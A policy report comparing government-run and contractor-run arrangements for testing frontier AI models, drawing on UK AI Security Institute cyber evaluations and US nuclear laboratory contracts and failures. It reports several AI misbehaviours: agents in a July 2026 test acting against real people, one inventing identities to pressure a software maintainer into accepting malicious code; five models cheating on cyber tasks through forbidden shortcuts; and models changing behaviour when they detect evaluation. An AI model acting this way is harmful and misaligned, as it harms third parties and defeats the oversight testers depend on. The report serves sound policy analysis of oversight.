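# Institutional models for government testing of frontier AI: who should own the laboratory and who should run it

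## What governments need in order to test an AI model themselves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models also do most of the testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before the developer releases the model. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to run their own evaluations. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. By 2024 the British body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American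 one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The American body later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Civil servants run both institutes. A state can also own a laboratory and pay an outside organisation to run it, as the US does for nuclear weapons design. It can sponsor a nonprofit research centre, or license private auditors. The choice depends on what testing a frontier model requires, and on which of those things a government can buy or hire and which it can only request.

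### Why a government would want its own testers

Developers are the first to learn what their models can do. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. A government without its own testers would have little means of checking such a disclosure. If a company announced nothing, that government could not tell whether the model was harmless or the company's tests were poor.

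*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of selective reporting, in which developers gave results only for models with safeguards switched on. This made the models look less dangerous than they would be once somebody found a way round the safeguards. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes an overseer able to evaluate what it oversees. He thinks disclosure alone cannot ensure this, because recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's internals and training logs does not fix that. If he is right, a state laboratory would make a government better able to evaluate models, but not fully able.

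### One evaluation, from question to finding

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of running OpenAI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The test is a useful example because AISI disclosed so much of what went wrong.

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say how the model would fare against a well-defended one. Because of this limitation, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examined whether a model could find and exploit a route into a company network whose security design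 had passed expert review and in which nobody had planted a way in.

Answering it meant building the network, which took experts five months, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review the architecture. The network's fictional owner does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems sit in three separate Windows domains, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators. This step used up the time of people who know both how organisations defend networks and how attackers get in.

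AISI also needed versions of the models that the public cannot get. It tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear. With the safeguards on, a refusal would have been evidence about the safeguards but would not have shown whether the model could do the task.

The runs themselves were simple to set up. Each agent (a model working by itself over many steps) started on a Linux machine with network access and no credentials. Its one objective was to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Based on those medians, the 23 successful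 runs cost roughly $7,000 in total, far less than five months of expert labour.

A low score would have been harder to interpret, because a model can fail when it lacks time, tools or a good prompt. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what it can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI found that a later version of the same model solved that network in 6 of 10 attempts, and solved a second network, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. A capability score is therefore best read as a minimum for one version of a model and one amount of effort. AISI applied the same caution to Zero Energy, where better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could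 have improved the results.

High scores can also mislead, because a tester who only counts solved tasks will credit a model with skills it may not have. AISI found that a misconfigured router had let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The testers had also turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in their simulation, and nobody was on duty to respond to alarms. In a separate set of AISI tests, covered in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models cheated on cyber tasks by using shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions.

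Given these limits, the tests show only that two models can, without human help, take over a small hardened network with no cloud services and no human defenders. The finding was still useful because it led the NCSC to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### The inputs

A government first needs access to the model. If its testers wait for release and use the public interface, the developer's guardrails and rate limits restrict what they can test, and the model may already be causing harm. Charnock and colleagues divide the access that developers can give before release into three levels.

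| Level | What the evaluator can do | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes from a version with safeguards reduced or removed, and sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Separates a refusal from a real limit of ability | Results depend heavily on the evaluator's elicitation |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Better estimates of the upper bound of a capability | An evaluator could work out the model's size and architecture |
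| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internal states, and retrain it towards any goal | Can expose capabilities that prompting misses entirely | An evaluator might recover parts of the model itself |

A developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that allow anyone who has them to run and alter the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Either arrangement protects the developer but leaves the state dependent on the developer's equipment.

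Time matters as much as depth. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. A test like Zero Energy takes longer than either period to build, so the test and the team must be in place before the model arrives. This is a strong argument for some kind of standing institution over experts whom a government calls in for each release.

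In Britain, access also depends on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from AISI. AISI did receive OpenAI's models for the Zero Energy tests. More money or skill at AISI would not have changed Anthropic's decision, and the choice between civil servants and contractors does not by itself affect access.

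A state can buy computing power and secure premises. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates what an enlarged CAISI would need. It cites other researchers' hypothesis that 128 to 512 top-end processors would be enough, compared with the 16,000 used to train one large Meta model. Security is harder, because some evaluations require the tester to host the model's weights, which a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to steal. The memo therefore calls for a core facility that is cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attack by a nation state. It estimates that the center would need $155–275 million to set up, $67–155 million a year to run, and 80 to 150 technical staff. This is one proposal's rough estimate, but even the lowest annual figure is several times CAISI's mid-2025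 budget of $10 million.

Some of those staff need security clearances, because judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon requires knowing the right answer, which is secret. The same is true, less strictly, of parts of biology. In May 2026 CAISI renegotiated its voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* adds that CAISI would test the models, including versions with reduced or removed safeguards, in classified environments. A private tester could match much of the work behind Zero Energy, but it could not use classified reference knowledge unless the government gave it access.

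Test premises must also contain a model's actions. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation as it ran, and the suspicious traffic was caught by general security monitoring. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

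Finally, government testers need permission to publish their results or act on them. AISI was able to publish a long list of defects in its own test. The Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement to release them after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy is sometimes justified, especially when a result would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the tests.

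### Who owns the facility and who employs the people

A government can own a laboratory and contract out the employment of its scientists, though debates about state laboratories often treat ownership and employment as one question. The owner controls the site, the equipment and the secrets, and can bring in a new operator. Pay, the speed of hiring, and whom the scientists answer to from day to day depend on who employs them.

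Under a government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) arrangement, state employees run a facility that the state owns, as at AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) one, the state owns the facility and an outside organisation employs the staff and runs it, as at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Private evaluators own and run their own facilities. The security company Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category. AISI also found that the newer model performed better.

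| | State employees run it | An outside organisation runs it |
|---|---|---|
| **The state owns it** | GOGO: AISI | GOCO: Los Alamos |
| **A private body owns it** | Rare; the nearest case is civil servants testing on a developer's own servers | Privately owned and operated: Irregular |

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a US body that an outside organisation runs for a government sponsor, under limits on its other work. FFRDCs belong in the right-hand column whether the state owns the site, as at Los Alamos, or the operator does. An arm's-length public body belongs in the top left with AISI, but a board or statute separates its staff from ministers.

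An institute with black-box access may own its simulated networks and employ every tester, while the model runs on the developer's machines. A laboratory can therefore be called "government-owned" even if the government does not own the model being tested.

### Four tests of an arrangement

Technical depth is the ability to build something like Zero Energy, elicit a model's best performance, and notice the faulty router before announcing a result. Published methods and admitted errors are better evidence of this ability than buildings and budgets, which are weak evidence.

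A testing body needs to handle model weights, classified material and the agents themselves safely. The July incident happened at an institute with capable staff, so a good reputation should not count for much when judging whether a body can do this. It matters more how quickly the body detects failures and whether it discloses them.

A government tester needs to be independent of both developers and politicians, and an arrangement that protects it from one may expose it to the other. A tester that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Araujo and colleagues record criticism that the first institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Politicians can also put pressure on testers. Officials at CAISSI, the former CAISI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP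 sources* (2026).

A government also needs to retain its expertise. No model solved the test called The Last Ones until April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its much harder successor. A testing body has to replace its best tests within months, so it needs to keep people who remember why the old ones stopped working, even when governments change and developers can offer higher salaries.

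## How a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory works

The United States adopted the GOCO arrangement during the Second World War, when the Army needed a secret laboratory to design an atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, first planned to put the scientists in uniform, but several physicists whom Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, hoped to recruit would not work under military command. In 1943 the University of California agreed to run the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under contract, which gave the scientists a civilian employer. The Army kept ownership of the land and control of the money and the secrets.

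The arrangement was also quick. The university already had a payroll, a purchasing office and the trust of academic scientists, and it could base salaries on people's previous pay instead of civil-service grades. The university had little say in the research. Industrial firms ran the project's factories on similar terms. DuPont, the chemical company, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the project in 1947 and kept the contractors.

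Officials brought in a company to run Sandia, in Albuquerque, because they wanted its management skills. Sandia began as the Los Alamos division that turned bomb designs into weapons the armed forces could store and use. By 1949 its work was engineering and production, and the University of California no longer wanted to run it. President Truman asked AT&T, the telephone company, to take over. AT&T owned both Bell Laboratories and a manufacturer, Western Electric, so its managers knew how to take a design from research into production. An AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia from November 1949 until 1993, charging only its costs. AT&T also had good reason to want the government's goodwill, because the Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate it from Western Electric.

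### What the contract covers

The Energy Department, which inherited the laboratories, calls its version a management and operating (M&O) contract. *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, defines this as an agreement to run or support a government-owned or government-controlled establishment for research, development, special production or testing. An AI testing laboratory would fit that definition, but only the Energy Department and other agencies with statutory authority can use these contracts. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, might first need an act of Congress.

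The regulation also bars operators from exercising regulatory powers, deciding basic government policy or supervising government staff. An operator could therefore test a model and report the results, but only government officials could decide to block its release.

The Los Alamos contract, which opens with a *Solicitation, Offer and Award* form, shows how the arrangement works. The sponsor is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, which pays for the laboratory and directs its work. The operator is Triad National Security, a company that the research nonprofit Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System formed solely to run Los Alamos.

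The government owns the site, and Triad needs written approval from NNSA's contracting officer to buy or lease any more land or buildings. Equipment that Triad buys with contract money becomes government property, as do the records it acquires or creates in doing the work, apart from categories such as personnel files, legal advice and internal corporate papers. Triad can keep rights in some inventions. At an AI laboratory, the records clause might matter more than the buildings clause, because the government would keep the test questions, transcripts and results if the operator left.

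NNSA reimburses Triad's allowable costs, so Triad does not have to finance the laboratory or bid a price for each year's work. Salaries are an allowable cost, and because the staff work for Triad rather than the federal government, the laboratory can pay them outside civil-service scales. However, NNSA will not reimburse executive pay above a government-wide cap. Allowable costs also include an $8 million annual payment to the local schools that Congress requires.

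### The federal office on site

NNSA keeps its own staff in a field office at Los Alamos, and the office's manager is Triad's main contact on operations and policy. Only a contracting officer can change the contract, waive its requirements or accept work that doesn't meet them. If another federal official asks for something outside the contract, Triad must wait for a formal change before acting, which gives it some protection from informal instructions.

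The office has wide powers over Triad. Triad must give NNSA's overseers complete access to its facilities, information and staff. Any federal or contractor employee can tell Triad to stop work that puts people in imminent danger. With approval from the head of NNSA or the energy secretary, the contracting officer can make Triad remove any employee, including its most senior manager. People have long disagreed about how closely federal staff should supervise an operator. An office that cannot judge the technical work can make little use of these powers.

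Two clauses protect the scientists' judgment. One gives scientific and engineering staff the right to publish and to take part in open debate, subject to secrecy and similar limits. The other bars the government from using its power over personnel in a way that affects the scientific integrity of the people who give the President and Congress independent judgments on the nuclear stockpile. A contract for AI testing would need a clause like the second, because a finding about a model could embarrass the sponsor as easily as the developer.

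### How the yearly plan sets the fee

The fee is what an operator earns above its reimbursed costs. At Los Alamos, the operator, Triad, receives a fixed part in monthly instalments, and the rest depends on a yearly score.

NNSA sets goals in a performance evaluation and measurement plan and assigns a sum of money to each goal. It tries to agree on the plan with the operator but can impose one, and can revise it until 60 days before the year ends. NNSA's *FY 2026 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, lists the evidence behind the score, including federal assessments, audits, inspections and the operator's self-assessments. An NNSA official then decides the amount and doesn't need the operator's agreement.

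The government also uses the plan to give political instructions. In February 2025, NNSA's *Modification 0246* (2025) removed diversity, equity and inclusion from Sandia's performance requirements, nearly five months into the year they covered. In March, NNSA's *Modification 0249* (2025) removed references to climate resilience and energy sustainability to comply with an executive order. Both changes concerned how Sandia runs itself, not its weapons research. Still, within weeks of taking office, a new administration had changed what it rewarded the operator for, so employing the staff through a contractor is weak protection against political pressure.

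### A worked example: Los Alamos in fiscal 2025

Triad could earn up to $50.8 million for its NNSA work in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), of which $28.5 million depended on performance, according to NNSA's *Modification No. P00230* (2025). NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Los Alamos gave Triad a score of 89%, or "Very Good".

The budget is harder to establish, but it was probably about $5.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The contract lists the money that NNSA committed to it each month, and the entries for that fiscal year add up to $4.2 billion. October 2024 has no entry, but one of $1.04 billion is dated 27 September, four days before the fiscal year began. Including it brings the total close to the previous year's, which makes the higher figure more plausible.

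| Los Alamos, fiscal 2025 | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed to the contract | $5.2 billion | 100% |
| Fixed fee | $22.3 million | 0.43% |
| Performance fee available | $28.5 million | 0.54% |
| Performance fee earned | $25.2 million | 0.48% |
| Performance fee lost | $3.3 million | 0.06% |
| Total fee earned | $47.5 million | 0.91% |

The total fee earned would be 1.1% of the lower budget figure. The table leaves out Triad's fixed fee of $3.6 million for work the laboratory did for other customers.

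The contract's "estimated cost" does not follow actual funding and has risen by a steady 2.2% a year since fiscal 2020. Measuring the fee against that estimate, which is $2.23 billion for the same year, would more than double the percentage. NNSA fixed the fee amounts when it awarded the contract in 2018. Between fiscal 2020 and 2025, the money committed to the contract rose by about 70%, while the maximum fee for NNSA work rose by about 11%. By contrast, the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory allows the fee to be reopened if the estimated fee base changes by 10%.

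### How strongly the fee can steer an operator

Triad lost $3.3 million, which is small compared with the budget but about 6% of the maximum fee it could have earned from NNSA's work. Since NNSA reimburses most of its costs, the fee is close to pure profit. Managers who answer to a parent organisation for that profit, and for a published grade, have a reason to care about the score. This is the best argument for performance fees, and it would apply equally to an AI laboratory.

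The scores vary little, however. Triad earned between 87% and 91% of its maximum performance fee each year from fiscal 2020 to 2025, and at 2025 rates the gap between its best and worst years was worth a little over $1 million. The operators of Sandia and Livermore did about as well in fiscal 2025, earning 92% and 91%, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, an analysis by the local campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs.

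A contractor can receive high scores despite clear shortfalls. Los Alamos carried out only five of ten planned experiments at a facility that X-rays mock weapons as they implode, and NNSA recorded violations of operating rules at its plutonium facility. Triad still earned 90% of the fee for its weapons goal, because NNSA judged that its accomplishments greatly outweighed the problems.

The penalty shrinks further when one goal covers many areas. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Sandia puts safety, security, finance, legal work, computing, emergency management and purchasing under one goal worth $1.07 million. NNSA criticised Sandia for recurring safety and operational events and for inconsistent or ineffective corrective measures. It scored the whole goal at 85%, which cost the operator about $160,000. Sandia's total performance fee was $10.7 million, less than the $13.05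 million fixed fee that NNSA's *Modification 0229* (2024) set for Sandia's work for other customers.

A sponsor can strengthen the incentive by grading one project separately. NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2025) for the Savannah River nuclear site gave the operator 89% for running the site but 39% for its plutonium plant project. Putting more of the fee at risk may have less effect. The operator of the Nevada test site has no fixed fee on its main work, yet it scored 91% in fiscal 2024, the same as Triad (NNSA, 2025). NNSA has also done the opposite at Sandia, where it raised the guaranteed fee to $25 million a year and cut the part at risk, according to Jacobson's *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee* (2014).

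Keeping the contract is worth far more to an operator than a better score. Ten points on the score are worth $2.8 million to Triad, while an extra year at Los Alamos is worth about $50 million. The contract had a five-year base period and five optional one-year extensions. NNSA could have awarded the extensions one at a time, but it exercised all five in autumn 2022, about a year before the first was due to start. Triad can expect to stay until 2028 unless NNSA ends the contract early. This gave the laboratory stability, but NNSA gave up its best means of influencing the operator years in advance.

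The sums would be much smaller for an AI laboratory. A fee of 0.91% on the running costs that the Federation of American Scientists' memo estimated for an enlarged CAISI would be $0.6 million to $1.4 million a year, which is unlikely to influence a large company. An operator would take the work for other reasons, such as prestige or early knowledge of new models, and the sponsor would need to know what they were.

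### Why most of the staff stay when the operator changes

The Federal Acquisition Regulation acknowledges that the government often has limited ability to replace an M&O contractor, because the work depends on rare expertise and continuity. The contract is designed to make replacement less disruptive. Triad inherited its predecessor's subcontracts, permits, leases and lawsuits, and must transfer its obligations to a successor if NNSA tells it to. If Triad moves the laboratory onto a parent organisation's computer systems, the data must be easy to transfer.

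A new operator normally brings in a senior team and offers jobs to almost everyone else already working at the laboratory. Triad had four months and $12.4 million to take over Los Alamos. A handover this short is feasible only because the buildings, equipment, records and most of the people stay. When Sandia's contract passed from a Lockheed Martin subsidiary to a Honeywell one, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Awards Sandia M&O Contract to Honeywell Subsidiary* reported, most employees likewise kept their jobs under the new employer.

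Staff also stay because few other employers need warhead designers. AI developers, by contrast, compete to hire testers. A well-drafted handover clause would keep an AI laboratory's records and equipment in place, but it could not prevent staff from leaving.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Triad's three parents guarantee its performance and are jointly liable for it, so they cannot escape their obligations by letting the company fail. The main exception is nuclear accidents, for which the Energy Department indemnifies its contractors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The department pays the public's claims and approved legal costs on their behalf, up to a limit that Congress set in 2005 at $10 billion per accident in the United States, adjusted for inflation.

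Triad insures against this risk only if the department asks it to, and the department then reimburses the cost. The indemnity holds even if Triad has broken its contract. In return, after the most serious accidents, Triad gives up defences such as arguing that it was not negligent, so most victims can obtain compensation without proving fault. With Triad indemnified, deterrence has to come from penalties. The department can fine operators for breaking nuclear safety rules and cut their fees after serious failures, and individuals can be prosecuted for knowing and wilful violations that cause a nuclear accident or could have caused one.

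Without this protection, few organisations would accept a risk of billions of dollars for a fee of $47.5 million. Price-Anderson does not cover AI. If a contractor had been running AISI's cyber tests during the July 2026 incident, its contract would have had to specify who paid for any damage. The theft of model weights could lead to far larger claims. The Los Alamos contract includes a second indemnity, under a 1958 law, for risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous. This kind of indemnity may be a better model for AI, because the sponsor and operator can specify the risks it covers.

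### The laboratory that civil servants run

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The government itself runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which works mainly on fossil fuels and related technologies. NETL grew out of government research stations, some of them part of the old Bureau of Mines, so its scientists were civil servants from the start.

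The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) has no contractor operating it, so the government pays no operator's fee, and its director is a federal employee. NETL can also award and manage research contracts for the Department of Energy, which the Los Alamos contract allows only government officials to do. But it has less freedom over staffing than a contractor-operated laboratory, because it must follow federal pay scales and hiring freezes, such as the one President Trump ordered in January 2025. NETL avoids some of these limits by using support contractors, whose employees work alongside its own.

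## Safety and security failures at contractor-run and government-run laboratories

Most of the Energy Department's well-documented failures happened under contractors because contractors run nearly all of its most dangerous sites, so the record doesn't show that contractors are less careful than civil servants. The official investigations are more useful for understanding how the division of work between government and contractor led to failures. In most of these cases the government contributed to the failure as owner, and sometimes each side relied on the other to notice a problem.

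### Rocky Flats

From 1975 to 1989 Rockwell International ran Rocky Flats, a federally owned plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and agreed to pay $18.5 million in fines. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

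Some of the illegally stored waste was "pondcrete", blocks that Rockwell made by mixing cement with toxic sludge from the plant's ponds. The US Supreme Court recounted the history in a 2007 ruling, *Rockwell v. United States ex rel. Stone*. The largest part of Rockwell's pay was a fee that the Energy Department set every six months, based partly on Rockwell's environmental and safety performance. Rockwell found in 1986 that some blocks had not hardened. In May 1988 blocks began to leak, thousands more turned out to be soft, and the department cut the fee. A jury later found that Rockwell had made false claims for payment, and the trial court ordered it to pay about $4.2 million. An operator has a reason to report fewer problems when its fee depends on its own reports.

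The department shared the blame, since one of its officials had acknowledged in a 1986 internal memo that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal. After the raid, Rockwell argued in court that it could not fulfill its contract without breaking environmental law, because it had no lawful place to send some of the waste. The department replaced Rockwell within months, but the plant never resumed making weapon cores. The cleanup lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion, although much of the contamination predated Rockwell's contract.

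### Two shutdowns at Los Alamos

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, which the University of California still ran, stopped almost all work there. A laser had partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. According to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. SecurityInfoWatch reported in May 2005 that an investigation had concluded the missing disks never existed.

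Most low-risk work resumed within a month, but some of the most hazardous work did not return to normal until May 2005. Reviews during the shutdown found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, more than 400 of which had to be fixed before work could restart. The shutdown therefore uncovered real problems, even though the disks that prompted it did not exist. The federal manager on site told GAO that the laboratory's safety culture was less rigorous than that of other Energy Department sites.

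The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, using a formula based on average pay and the share of each unit's work that had stopped. NNSA, the sponsor, could not verify this estimate and calculated an upper limit of $370 million by treating each unit as fully closed until all its work had resumed. GAO found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded the hours that staff spent on the shutdown.

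NNSA reimbursed almost all of the cost, since the contract allowed shutdowns for serious safety and security concerns. It disputed $14.3 million, between 4% and 12% of the total, depending on the estimate. GAO thought the reimbursement was reasonable, and there is a good argument for it, since a director would hesitate to order a shutdown if the operator had to pay for it. But reimbursement also meant that the public paid for the results of years of poor discipline.

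The second shutdown, which began in June 2013, lasted much longer. The laboratory paused work at its plutonium facility because it could not show that it was controlling the risk of criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction that can kill people nearby. The operator by then was Los Alamos National Security, a company that had replaced the university in 2006.

The causes had been known for years. NNSA found in 2005 that the laboratory relied too heavily on its experts' knowledge and did not meet the required standards. The operator drew up a plan in 2006 but never finished it, and then the experts began to leave. Kupferer and McComb (2013), in *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reported that the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified criticality analysts, helped by three part-time subcontractors, but needed 17. Of the laboratory's 513 operations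 with material that can sustain a chain reaction, 135 had no safety evaluation. Staff usually worked from posted notices instead of written procedures, and some of the notices were unclear.

Kupferer and McComb worked for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal watchdog outside the Energy Department. In its covering letter, the board blamed flaws in both federal oversight and the contractor's system for checking itself. The contractor's staff found nine of the 15 criticality infractions recorded at the facility in the first half of 2013. NNSA's local office found five and the board's staff found one, so without outside inspectors those six might have gone unrecorded.

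The decision to stop also seems to have started with federal staff. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), four federal safety experts took their concerns to Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, who telephoned the laboratory's director and urged him to close the facility. He was reluctant because he believed the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but he agreed, and work stopped within a day. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013), however, told the board that the laboratory and the government shared the concerns behind the pause. On either account, NNSA could act because it employed people who understood the danger, although it had known of the underlying weakness for eight years.

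The director had told staff to expect a pause of less than a year. *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls* (Jacobson, 2014) describes an Energy Department report that found the criticality programme still "inadequate" in July 2014. A year later, the inspector general of the Department of Energy (2015) found that the facility still had not fully resolved long-standing problems with its criticality controls. Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL* reported NNSA's eventual announcement that the facility was back in full operation. The Center for Public Integrity disputed this in 2017, writing that the laboratory had done only exercises and dry runs of its most important work. By then the laboratory had missed 29 planned tests of plutonium cores from existing warheads. It estimated internally that it was losing more than $1 million a day in productivity.

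### Y-12 and the contractor's own assurance system

Y-12, in Tennessee, processes and stores the uranium for US nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the site's store of highly enriched uranium and defaced the building. Guards did not see the activists until they had cut the third fence. The government was spending about $150 million that year on security at the site.

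The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes several failures. A fixed camera covering the stretch of fence where the intruders entered had been out of service for about six months. Another camera did show the intruders, but the officer operating it did not notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it came from maintenance workers.

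Federal officials on the site knew that much of the security equipment was broken. They explained their inaction by pointing to the contractor assurance system, an operator's own programme for assessing its work, recording problems and tracking repairs. Under this approach, federal staff inspect less and rely more on the operator's findings. This has some logic because the operator has far more staff and sees the work every day, and federal inspections can duplicate its checks.

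Federal officials at Y-12 believed that the system no longer allowed them to intervene. If the contractor had identified a fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look when an alarm went off, they thought they could not make it repair the fault. One official said they had been told not to report on "how" contractors did their work, only on whether the mission was accomplished. Some substitutes were at risk of becoming permanent.

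Washington got its information mainly from the contractors. They assessed themselves, the federal site office used those assessments in its quarterly reports, and NNSA used the reports to rate security at Y-12 highly. Senior officials regarded the site as one of the best performers in the weapons complex. A separate federal review in May 2012 was also favourable, but it covered only the alarm system. Contractor and federal managers both received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither group worked out what the faults meant together.

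The inspector general concluded that confidence in the site's security had been unjustified and that the government should think carefully before reducing federal oversight any further. He recommended that NNSA check that contractors' reports were accurate and complete, and clarify its local office's authority. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* had already reported in 2008 that the laboratory's officials said their assurance system was not fully deployed and its measures might not be fully effective.

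NNSA had also divided the work badly. One contractor managed the site and its cameras, while another, under a separate contract with NNSA, supplied the guards. This split had already caused problems by 2006, when the inspector general found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers had been too small for the sights on the guards' weapons because the guard company had not passed on the correct measurements. The government's budget decisions also weakened security. NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium store, and the guard company had cut patrols after NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget.

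After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the site's main contractor and asked the contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, drew on a later inspector general's report, which found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on physical security without a comprehensive method for integrating its security and access systems.

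An AI laboratory would be prone to the same problem. If the sponsor received only scores and a statement that the tests met the agreed standard, it would be relying on the operator's opinion of its own work. To check that work, federal staff would need to read transcripts and rerun some of the tests.

### The drum that burst at WIPP

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a government-owned repository in the salt beds of New Mexico, more than 2,000 feet underground. On 14 February 2014, a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos burst there. The workers who packed it had mixed nitrate salts with wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent, and the mixture heated up until pressure forced off the lid.

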